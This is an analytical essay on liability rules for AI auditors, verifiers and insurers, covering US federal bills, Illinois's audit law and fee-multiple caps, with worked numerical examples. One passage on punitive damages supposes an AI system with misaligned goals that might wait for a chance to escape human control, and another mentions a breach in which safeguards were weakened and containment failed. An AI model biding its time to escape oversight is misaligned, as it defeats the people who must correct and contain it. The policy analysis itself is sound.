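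This is a plausible prediction, but Brundage and colleagues do not say how many evaluators have refused work for this reason. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from protection. Even so, the group recommends much less than full immunity. Its "targeted safe harbors" would legally protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. A court could decide after a dispute whether an auditor had met these conditions. Either the developer or the auditor should still be liable for harm that the audit covered.

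As an example of a threatening lawsuit, Brundage and colleagues describe a developer suing over an honest report that has hurt its sales or share price. They would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of people who test their models in good faith. Developers could promise much of this by contract, without a new law. To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects American company auditors, with power to fine AI auditors and revoke their accreditation.

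The federal proposals, both in the U.S. House of Representatives, go considerably further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June. The text of a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July. Both would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that assess whether a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois has already enacted its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

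| | Great American AI Act (draft of 2 June) | FRONTIER Act (text of 22 July) | Illinois act (signed in July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hire a verifier | Annual revenue above $500 million | For an IVO, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years; for a compliance auditor, $50 million and $1 billion | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Verifier's liability to victims of a catastrophe | None for a licensed IVO, except for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct | The same for a licensed IVO; no shield for the compliance auditor as such | No special liability or shield in the audit provisions |
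| Developer's liability to victims | No shield; state common-law claims survive | No shield; state laws of general application survive | No new right for victims to sue |

The immunity in both federal texts covers "all claims for loss" that result when a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that a licensed IVO has assessed. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, though the June draft does not require a single incident. An IVO could therefore face an ordinary lawsuit over an incident that did $900 million of property damage, but not over one that did $2 billion.

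The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO causes by wilful misconduct. The texts take their definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional wrong, without justification, in disregard of a risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. The June draft still includes a requirement that plaintiffs describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure" they were given, which the July bill drops.

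Victims must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They cannot demand documents from the IVO until it has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

The exception does not cover property. Suppose an IVO knowingly gives a false report on a model that then carries out a cyberattack, causing $5 billion of damage and no injuries. Both texts forbid an IVO to lie in its reports, and it could lose its licence, but the victims could recover nothing from it. They could still sue the developer, which neither text shields. If the developer can pay, this may avoid the gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about. The FRONTIER Act also lacks a public fund to compensate injured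 people, which the vaccine law has.

The immunity probably does not cover the lawsuit that Brundage and colleagues gave as their example, because a developer that sues over a critical report when no catastrophe has happened is not claiming for loss from one. The bill would thus protect an IVO from lawsuits by people a model had harmed, but not from lawsuits by a developer that disliked its findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office does not explain this limit or mention the immunity at all.

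IVOs would still have a legal incentive to do good work if they were immune from lawsuits. Under the June draft, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risks, apparently even if the IVO had been careful. This resembles strict liability, with the firm losing its future business as the penalty. The July bill lets the IVO keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

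The threat of losing a licence may be less severe than it looks. If only two or three organisations have licences, a regulator will hesitate to close one, as Coffee feared would happen with the Big Four accounting firms. Revoking a licence also does not compensate victims.

The compliance auditor in the July bill checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, while an IVO judges whether that framework is good enough. The bill gives immunity only to IVOs, so an unlicensed compliance auditor would remain exposed to ordinary lawsuits. An IVO may hire specialists for parts of its work. The bill makes these specialists "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations. It does not clearly extend the immunity to them, though small specialist testers may need it most.

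Immunity for developers would protect the main defendant, the company that built the model, which remains liable when only the verifier is immune. Some proposals would give developers protection in return for submitting to audits. Brundage and colleagues think the case for this is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented. They warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

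The audit provisions of Illinois's SB 315 require an auditor to be competent and to have no financial interest in the developer, and they forbid payment that depends on the result. They neither create a special liability for the auditor nor protect it from existing law. The act gives private individuals no new right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins report in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

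Supporters of capped strict liability would say that a cap addresses the fear of ruin without removing liability. With a fee multiple of 10, a verifier that charges $2 million could owe at most $20 million after a billion-dollar disaster. It could plan for that sum, and the law could require it to carry insurance. This reply is less convincing on legal costs, because a verifier would still need lawyers to argue over whether its approval contributed to the harm. Legislators could reduce that problem by counting legal costs towards the cap, though victims would then receive less.

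Critics of immunity could also ask why protection for a young field should last after the field is established. The June draft's immunity would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the July bill has no expiry date. Illinois may provide some evidence on whether verifiers need immunity, because developers there must hire auditors from January 2028, and those auditors will have no special protection from liability. If competent firms compete for that work, it will be harder to argue that the field cannot exist without immunity. But the July bill could prevent that test by overriding state laws that require such audits.

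## The case for making an insurer bear the risk

Capped liability, fault-based liability and immunity all leave clients free to choose and pay their own gatekeepers. Some scholars see this as the underlying problem and would have an insurer choose the gatekeeper instead. The insurer would have to pay if the accounts were false or the AI model did harm, so it would lose its own money by hiring a lenient one. Coffee's 2004 proposal treated auditors as if they were insurers, but these scholars would use an actual insurance company.

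### Financial statement insurance

Ronen (2014), in *Post-Enron Reform*, an article first published in 2002, proposed that companies stop hiring auditors and instead buy insurance that pays investors if the accounts are false. Ronen doubted that heavier penalties would keep auditors honest. Auditors recover the average cost of lawsuits through their fees, without charging each client for the risk it brings. The scheme would work like this:

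1. The company asks an insurer for a proposal. The insurer sends someone to assess the company's industry, managers, accounting policies and internal controls.
2. The insurer offers a maximum amount of cover at a stated premium, usually with smaller amounts at other prices.
3. Shareholders vote for the maximum, for an amount that the managers recommend, or for no insurance.
4. If they choose insurance, the insurer appoints and pays an auditor, who plans the audit together with the risk assessor.
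5. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, the policy takes effect. If not, the company has to negotiate new terms or go without.
6. The auditor's published opinion states the premium and the amount of cover.

When investors allege a misstatement, an organisation representing them notifies the insurer. Together they appoint an independent expert, and the insurer pays whatever losses the expert finds, up to the policy limit.

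Ronen expected companies to compete for high cover at a low premium, because investors would read it as a sign of reliable accounts. Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath (2004), in *Financial Statements Insurance*, tested this in a mathematical model where managers can attract money by lowering the quality of their accounts. In the model, companies voluntarily improve their accounts if the insurer controls the auditor's pay and publishes the premium. But if the company still pays the auditor, it can get the auditor to overstate the quality of the accounts to the insurer. The premium is then uninformative, and if managers gain enough from attracting money, every company chooses the lowest quality allowed.

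A low limit on cover also weakens an insurer's incentive to pay for careful work, just as a low limit on liability weakens an auditor's incentive to do it. In the invented audit from the first section, an insurer that covered only $10 million of the $500 million loss would save just $200,000 in claims by spending $800,000 on careful work, so it would do better to hire a careless auditor. Careful work pays for itself only once the cover reaches $40 million, at a premium of at least $1.2 million. An insurer that covered the full loss would want careful work but would have to charge at least $5.8 million, as would an auditor with unlimited strict liability, so insurance doesn't make the risk any cheaper.

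Ronen argued that companies could afford the premiums because somebody already bears these losses. If investors recovered no more than they do now, the premiums should be no more than companies already spend on audits, directors' insurance and settlements. To offer larger cover, the insurer could buy contracts that pay out when a misstatement brings down the company's share price. This hedge works only when the loss is a fall in the price of a traded share, so it would do little for an insurer facing claims from the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

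In *Choosing Gatekeepers* (2004), Cunningham worked out how the scheme could fit American law. Companies could choose between insurance and a traditional audit. The policy would replace the liability of the auditor and the company, but directors, lawyers and underwriters would still face liability. Cunningham thought Coffee's and Partnoy's rules would probably improve on existing law but would "assuage symptoms without curing the disease", because managers would still hire the auditor.

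Coffee objected that an insurer might want its auditor to hide an error discovered after the policy took effect, because revealing it would trigger a claim. Ronen (2003) had already argued in *Financial Statement Insurance* that a serious error would probably come out anyway, and that the insurer would then owe more because more people would have bought shares at inflated prices. But once losses have passed the policy limit, further delay does not increase what the insurer owes. Cunningham suggested fining insurers a multiple of the losses they would otherwise have paid, with criminal penalties for the staff responsible.

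Nobody has shown that the scheme works in practice. NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* quotes a 2014 article in *The Economist* that called the scheme the most elegant solution but noted that no insurer had offered such cover voluntarily. Ronen had expected a slow start. He suggested that regulators temporarily require a minimum amount of cover and that a federal insurer gather experience until private insurers took over.

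### Weil's proposal for AI developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a similar case for frontier AI. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026), published a week after the date on the FRONTIER Act's text, he objects that developers would choose and pay the IVOs that assess them. IVOs would then compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would need expertise to identify them, and the reason for using private verifiers was that it lacks that expertise.

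Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do so. It would then monitor the developer during the policy, and could make further cover conditional on fixing safety problems. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

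Weil's insurer would pay only if the developer was legally liable, whereas Ronen's would pay whenever the accounts were materially false. Comments published as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025) warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If victims have to prove negligence and usually can't, q is low and the insurer has little reason to care how safe the developer is. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil has therefore combined insurance with strict liability in other work, and would require more cover for more dangerous models.

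Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body whose safety mark appears on billions of products, but Weil thinks UL's history weakens the case for IVOs. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed accurate tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who didn't buy it. Weil prefers the model of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harming others, so insurers want ratings that predict claims.

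These examples support Weil's point about incentives better than they support applying it to frontier AI. Car insurers handle so many crashes that a bad rating system would soon show up in their claims. A frontier AI insurer might have fewer than ten clients and go years without a large claim.

### Losses too large to insure

Weil accepts that insurance cannot deal with the most extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Suppose an insurer can pay at most $5 billion on a policy, and the developer's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000, so it has little reason to charge for the risk or to look for it. Weil concludes that an insurer would have no more at stake in such risks than a paid auditor,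 and Weil would keep some direct public oversight for them.

Among other remedies, Weil proposes making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Reactor operators must buy as much private insurance as they can get. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of every licensed reactor contribute, including those that had nothing to do with it. A similar rule for AI would make more money available to pay each judgment and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' precautions. It would also make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones, and the money would still run out in a catastrophe as costly as COVID-19. Five developers contributing $20 billion each would raise $100 billion, less than 1 per cent of the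 pandemic's estimated cost.

The government could also bear part of the loss, as it does under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed in 2002 after the 11 September attacks. The Act limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, but Weil notes that Congress could choose another figure. Public money does more to compensate victims than to prevent harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that make firms take too little care.

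In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil's most distinctive remedy is therefore for courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller incidents that could have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that reveals its misaligned goals while doing limited damage, when a shrewder system might have waited for a chance to escape human control.

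A hypothetical case shows how large the damages might have to be. A developer's practices carry a 1 per cent chance of a near miss and a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. For the developer to expect to pay that much through near misses alone, the damages for each near miss would have to be $10 billion (1 per cent of which is $100 million). A court would have to estimate both probabilities, and the developer would need to be able to pay $10 billion.

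The remedy also depends on dangerous systems causing near misses before they cause a catastrophe. Weil concedes that it would not work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepted that developers might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. The damages should therefore be heaviest for incidents where preventing the smaller harm also does most to prevent a catastrophe.

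Weil thinks many measures that reduce ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, including better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed. But an insurer will pay for these measures only as far as its own expected claims justify.

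### Insurance compared with a fee multiple

| | Coffee's fee multiple | Financial statement insurance | Weil's mandatory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | The client | The insurer | The insurer |
| Most that the gatekeeper or insurer owes | k times the highest recent annual fees | The cover that shareholders vote for | The policy limit, which must meet a legal minimum |
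| Who pays for losses above that | The client and others whom investors can sue | Directors and others; Cunningham leaves open whether the company or auditor could owe more | The developer, until it runs out of money |

Insurance can put far more money at stake on an evaluator's verdict than a cap based on the evaluator's fee. A legislature could require $1 billion of insurance without changing the fee, whereas under a cap of 10 times the fee, the evaluator would have to charge $100 million to put that much at stake. Insurance also avoids the problem Partnoy raises, that an auditor cannot charge a risky client more without raising its own liability, because an insurer can double the premium without changing the amount insured.

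Clients would still choose their insurer under both schemes, and Ronen's 2003 article also lets the company pick an auditor from the insurer's approved list. Unlike an IVO with immunity, a lenient insurer eventually pays for its mistakes. But if claims are rare, the insurer can charge too little for years before anyone finds out. Ronen and Cunningham both acknowledged that insurers might undercut each other in this way.

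The two approaches could also work together. In Ronen's scheme the insurer can sue its auditor for bad work, and a contract could limit the auditor's liability to a multiple of the audit fee. An AI insurer could offer an evaluator the same terms. The evaluator would then risk losing money for bad work without having to cover all the losses from a catastrophe.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

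Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. This problem is called moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making clients pay part of each loss and by charging careless clients more. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would do much to reduce many AI risks, based on two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers had little data because companies kept many attacks secret. When ransomware claims surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. They usually judged a client's security by questionnaire, partly because clients disliked closer inspection and could switch insurers. Most premiums therefore depended on a client's revenue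 or industry, and better security earned little or no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help clients limit their liability, for example by bringing in lawyers early, without making the systems much safer. They would prefer that governments require companies to report incidents.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and can charge more where they are unsure. Weil also cites cyber insurance as a success, because insurers sold it while the data were still coming in. This shows that insurers will sell cover without good data, but Schwarcz and Wolff complain that the cover did not reduce the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, and credits nervous cyber insurers with making safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff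 agree that many insurers require such safeguards, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which work best.

With only a few frontier developers to cover, an insurer could inspect each one closely. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, therefore proposes a single specialised insurer for their catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders would own. Developers could not threaten to leave for a more lenient competitor. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the insurance requirement with an insurer that it owned itself. Weil's plan instead relies on competition between insurers to get the price right.

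One objection concerns the strict liability that Weil would put behind the insurance. Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette, argues that it would often make a developer's insurer pay for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Consumers would pay for this duplication through higher prices. The argument is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, whose losses could exceed both kinds of insurance.

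Insurers may refuse to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Weil points out that some insurers sell AI cover, including Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. But those policies cover much smaller losses than a frontier developer might cause.

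Even if the law requires developers to buy insurance, insurers may decline to sell it. The terrorism insurance law dealt with this by effectively requiring insurers to offer cover while the government shared the losses. Without something similar, developers might have to stop work because no insurer would cover them. Weil is content for a developer to slow down or change course if it can't afford the premium for what it wants to do. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the danger, but an insurer may also refuse cover because it doesn't know how large the danger is.

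## Does a penalty capped at a multiple of fees change behaviour?

A gatekeeper may behave well without being liable for the whole loss that its client could cause. How much liability it needs depends on the decision it faces, so a cap that is ample for one decision can be a thousand times too low for another. The gatekeeper may have to decide whether to approve a client it knows to be dishonest, how thoroughly to investigate a client it knows little about, or whether to approve a client that will probably do good but might do serious harm.

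### Approving a client known to be dishonest

Coffee's fee multiple was mainly meant to deter an auditor that finds a fraud from signing anyway. Such an auditor weighs the gain from keeping the client against the penalty it expects to pay. If investors lose more than the cap, the auditor owes kF whenever harm occurs and a claim succeeds, so its expected penalty is q × p × kF. If that penalty is larger than the gain, the auditor can expect to lose money by signing.

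Suppose that keeping the client is worth n years of fees, or nF. The auditor will refuse to sign if

q × p × kF > nF, or equivalently k > n / (q × p).

The best argument for basing the cap on fees is that the fee cancels out, so the same multiple works for large and small clients as long as the odds of paying and the number of years at stake are the same. A fixed cap of $10 million, by contrast, would be ten times an annual fee of $1 million but only a fifth of an annual fee of $50 million.

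The table uses invented figures to show what the multiple has to exceed.

| Chance that the auditor ends up paying (q × p) | One year of fees at stake | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 100 | 200 |

A penalty of 10 times annual fees deters an auditor with one year of fees at stake if its chance of paying is above 10 per cent. With five years at stake, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. With ten years at stake, the penalty is too low even if the auditor is certain to pay.

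This overstates the problem, because an auditor that loses a client loses the profit, not the whole fee. In the invented audit from the first section, profit is a fifth of the fee. Ten years of profit is worth two years of fees, so a multiple of 10 is enough if the chance of paying is above 20 per cent. Consulting work can raise the multiple needed. On the average fees that Partnoy cites, if the cap counted only audit fees, the multiple would have to be about three and a half times as high to outweigh the loss of both kinds of work.

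Partnoy also asked how a regulator would allow for interest rates, since the auditor compares a penalty with a stream of future fees. A client that will stay indefinitely is worth ten times its annual fee at an interest rate of 10 per cent, and twenty times at 5 per cent. The penalty may also come years after the auditor signs. At 10 per cent, a $10 million penalty due in five years is equivalent to about $6.2 million today.

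A gatekeeper's chance of paying depends partly on how hard others look for fraud. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, points out that officials who catch more wrongdoers also expose more of the gatekeepers who let them through, so strictly liable gatekeepers react strongly to changes in enforcement. If investigators became twice as likely to uncover a fraud, the multiple could be half as large and still have the same deterrent effect. A multiple that had worked well might stop working if the investigators' budget shrank, even if the law stayed the same.

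Partnoy also asked about a client that pays small fees for years and then a very large one in the year of the fraud. Coffee's cap is based on the highest annual fee in recent years, so each extra dollar of that fee adds k dollars to the cap and q × p × k dollars to the expected penalty. With a multiple of 10, the extra dollar costs the auditor more than it brings in only if the chance of paying, q × p, is above 10 per cent. Below that, the client can still get the auditor to sign by raising the fee.

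Setting the multiple too high would do little damage if it applied only to gatekeepers who knew what they were approving. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, studied when internet companies should pay for their users' misconduct. He argued that there is little danger of deterring too much when a company knows that material is illegal, because such material nearly always does more harm than good. But if liability depends on knowledge, companies have a reason to avoid finding out. Hamdani cites a 1999 report that eBay chose not to screen auctions before they appeared so that it wouldn't know what was in them. Under strict liability, an auditor gains nothing by avoiding knowledge, since it owes the same amount either way, but honest auditors also face the high multiple. Criminal law is another way to single out the dishonest. Shavell notes that the threat of prison may deter people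 whom the loss of their assets would not, although imprisonment is expensive.

### How thoroughly to investigate

Most auditors don't know whether a new client is dishonest, and have to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Partnoy starts from a standard principle in the economics of deterrence, that the expected penalty should equal the expected harm. An auditor in that position values a reduction in risk exactly as much as investors do. Under a cap it values the reduction less whenever the harm exceeds the cap. Its internalised share, the part of the expected harm that it expects to pay itself, is then

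q × kF / H.

With a fee of $1 million, a multiple of 10 and a harm of $500 million, the auditor's share of the harm is 2 per cent if every claim succeeds and 1 per cent if half do. An auditor with a 2 per cent share will spend at most 2 cents to spare investors a dollar of expected loss. That is too little to justify $800,000 of careful work, as it was for the insurer whose policy covered only $10 million. A $10 million cap is too low to make this auditor look for fraud, though it may be enough to stop it from covering up a fraud it has already found.

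Coffee wanted the penalty to exceed the auditor's gain, while Partnoy wanted it to track the harm to society. Coffee's standard suits cases where an auditor knowingly signs false accounts. That conduct has no net benefit to society, so any penalty larger than the gain is enough to deter it. Partnoy's standard suits decisions about how thorough an audit should be, because every audit leaves some risk, and deciding how much is worth removing requires comparing the cost of the work with the size of the harm.

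Partnoy predicted that if the penalty were a multiple of fees, gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. In his example, a gatekeeper would owe the same multiple of its revenue for a fraud that costs investors $100 as for one that costs them $100 million. Whether this is right depends on whether the multiple is a flat penalty or a true cap, under which the gatekeeper owes the smaller of the harm (H) and the multiple of its fee (kF). The figures below assume a fee of $1 million and a multiple of 10.

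| Harm from the fraud (H) | Auditor owes under a flat penalty | Auditor owes under a true cap | Share of the harm under a true cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 million | $100 | 100 per cent |
| $5 million | $10 million | $5 million | 100 per cent |
| $100 million | $10 million | $10 million | 10 per cent |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 0.1 per cent |

Under a flat penalty, the auditor would spend up to $200,000 to cut the chance of the $100 fraud from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, although investors would gain only $2. Partnoy's complaint about small frauds is therefore correct for a flat penalty, but not for the capped insurance policy that Coffee described, under which the auditor would owe $100 and spend at most $2. The complaint about large frauds is correct for both, because cutting the chance of the $100 million fraud by the same amount would be worth $2 million to investors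 and only $200,000 to the auditor.

Large frauds can account for most of the harm even when they are rare. Suppose that nine frauds in ten cost $6 million each and the tenth costs $600 million. Under a $10 million cap, the auditor pays in full for the nine smaller frauds but bears only about 10 per cent of the total harm.

The cap can also lead an auditor to choose checks that help investors less. Suppose it has time for one more check. One option would cut the chance of a $10 million fraud by two percentage points, which would be worth $200,000 to investors. The other would cut the chance of a $1 billion fraud by one point, which would be worth $10 million. With a $10 million cap, the first check reduces the auditor's expected liability by $200,000 and the second by only $100,000, so the auditor looks for the smaller fraud.

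Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* compares capped liability with liability for a fixed proportion of the harm. It deals with accidents in general, but the comparison closely fits Coffee's cap and Partnoy's share-of-damages rule. When care affects only the chance of harm, a cap and a share that require the same payment lead to the same care. For example, if a fraud would cost $500 million, a $25 million cap has the same effect as a 5 per cent share.

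A better argument for Partnoy's rule than the $100 fraud is that a percentage share can encourage care that reduces the size of the harm, even when a cap does not. Suppose that a client has a 2 per cent chance of a fraud that would cost investors $500 million, and that $100,000 of extra audit work would catch it early enough to hold the loss to $300 million. The work would reduce investors' expected loss by $4 million. An auditor with a $10 million cap would owe $10 million in either case, so it would skip the work. With a 5 per cent share, it would owe $15 million instead of $25 million. The work would then reduce its expected liability by $200,000, which is more than the work costs, so it would do it. A cap would have to exceed $305 million to have the same effect, which is more than 305 times a $1 million fee.

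The cap would be higher if it were based on the gatekeeper's revenue from all its clients. A firm with 200 clients at $1 million each would then have a cap of $2 billion, enough to cover the $500 million fraud in full. Huang appears to read Coffee's proposal this way, and objects that every honest client a gatekeeper takes on would raise what it owes for missing one dishonest client. Honest clients would pay a surcharge that closer scrutiny could not remove, because it is unrelated to how risky they are. The objection is sound for a cap based on total revenue. But as Partnoy describes the proposal, the cap depends only on revenue from the dishonest client, which doesn't change when the gatekeeper takes on an honest one.

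All these calculations assume that the gatekeeper pays the penalty itself. Coffee would let auditors insure against it, which can weaken an already small incentive. Shavell proved that if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, compulsory full insurance leads those customers to take no care. If an insurer paid the whole $10 million and charged careful and careless auditors the same premium, the auditor's internalised share would fall from 2 per cent to zero.

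### Approving a client that might do harm

Even after a thorough investigation, a gatekeeper may be unsure whether its client will do harm. Approval can still be the right decision, because the client's product may be valuable. But a gatekeeper liable for all the harm will refuse too often, because it gains only a fee from approval while others get most of the benefit.

Hamdani made this argument about internet providers. In April 2000 the rock group Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to share music through Napster. Yale blocked Napster immediately. The students lost the service, but Yale earned nothing from their music sharing, so it had little reason to risk liability by keeping Napster available.

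Hamdani illustrates the problem using the example of a company that hosts a website full of photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the website's owner, and one in ten infringes somebody's copyright, for which the penalty is 1,000. Two filters are available, each costing 20 per photograph. The accurate filter catches half the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. The aggressive filter catches 60 per cent but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones. If the owner were liable, it would choose the accurate filter, which leaves it with 120 per photograph instead of 110. If the host is liable and receives a flat fee, it chooses the aggressive filter, because that lowers its costs, including expected penalties, from 70 to 60 per photograph and it ignores the value of the lost photographs.

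Hamdani shows that reducing the penalty fully corrects excessive refusals only if the gatekeeper loses money each time it refuses. A host paid a flat fee loses nothing by removing one more doubtful photograph until customers become annoyed enough to leave, so it removes too many however small the penalty is. If the host instead received 10 per cent of the website's revenue, it would choose the accurate filter at any penalty below 200.

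A fee multiple is a penalty reduced in this way, and in a favourable case it leads the gatekeeper to refuse only the products that should be refused. Suppose a client pays $1 million for approval of a product that would bring benefits worth $1 billion but might do $10 billion of harm. The product is worth approving if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of $10 billion is $1 billion. A gatekeeper liable for the full $10 billion would compare its expected liability with its $1 million fee, and refuse if the chance of harm was above 0.01 per cent. If its liability were $10 million, ten times the fee, it would refuse if the chance was above 10 per cent.

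The right multiple in this example is the ratio of the harm to the benefit, divided by q. If only half of all claims succeeded, it would be 20. If the benefit were $100 million, it would be 100. Legislators would therefore need a rough idea of both harm and benefit for each kind of client. A single multiple would make gatekeepers too lenient with some clients and too strict with others. Hamdani concedes that reducing penalties gives up part of strict liability's main advantage, which is that courts and legislators don't have to work out how much monitoring is desirable.

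The example also assumes that the gatekeeper gives up its fee when it refuses. Illinois bans paying AI auditors according to the result, which is a sensible protection against bribery, but it means that an auditor keeps its fee whatever it decides. Like the host with a flat fee, a gatekeeper in that position has a reason to refuse if there is any penalty, and it loses money by refusing only if it would have had future business from the client. If refusing would lose it five years of fees, the correct multiple in the example rises from 10 to 50. Dependence on a client tempts a gatekeeper to approve dishonest clients, but can also stop it from refusing everybody.

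Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, propose a different adjustment for online platforms: subtracting the benefit to other people from the damages. In their example, some content does 40 of harm to bystanders, gives users a benefit of 15 and earns the platform 30. The content is worth keeping because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, but the platform will remove it if it owes the full 40 and keep it only if damages are reduced to 25. This works when the harm is certain, but it would do little for the gatekeeper in the invented case, where the harm is unlikely but enormous. Subtracting $1 billion from $10 billion still leaves $9 billion, and the gatekeeper would refuse if the chance of harm was above about 1 in 9,000.

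Another reason to set penalties below the harm, according to Huang, is that a client refused by one gatekeeper can try another. If the second gatekeeper would stop half of the bad clients, the first prevents only half of the harm by refusing them. But Huang also sees a dilemma, because a lower penalty does less to deter a gatekeeper with a financial interest in its client from going along with misconduct.

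Even a multiple that leads to the right verdicts leaves gatekeepers doing too little work. In the invented case, the fee is one thousandth of the benefit and the liability is one thousandth of the harm, so the gatekeeper weighs approval in the right proportions. But it pays the full cost of its work. A $1 million test that cuts the chance of harm from 3 per cent to 2 per cent would reduce expected harm by $100 million but would reduce the gatekeeper's expected liability by only $100,000, so the gatekeeper will skip it.

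The gatekeeper would value the test fully only if its liability were $10 billion, or 10,000 times the fee, and it would then refuse almost every client. No multiple produces both the right verdict and the right amount of work when the fee is so small relative to the benefit, as it may be in AI evaluation. One solution is to set the amount of work separately. Hamdani suggests that where reduced penalties fail, regulators or courts could specify how much monitoring a company must do and make it liable only if it does less.

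### Strict and fault-based liability under the same cap

A standard of this kind makes fault an issue again. A low cap weakens strict liability more than fault-based liability, as low assets do in Shavell's analysis. A simple example shows by how much. Suppose that $500,000 of extra work cuts the chance of a very large harm from 3 per cent to 2 per cent.

Under strict liability, the work reduces the gatekeeper's chance of paying by one percentage point, which is worth more than $500,000 only if the cap exceeds $50 million, or 50 times a $1 million fee. Under fault-based liability, the work removes the entire 3 per cent chance, so the cap only has to exceed about $16.7 million, or about 17 times the fee. A cap of 10 times the fee is too low under either rule.

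The difference between the caps is greatest when careful work removes little of the risk. If the same $500,000 cut the chance of harm only from 3 to 2.9 per cent, strict liability would need a cap of $500 million, while fault-based liability would still need one of $16.7 million. The work would still be worthwhile if the harm was larger than $500 million. If careful work removed the risk completely, both rules would need the same cap.

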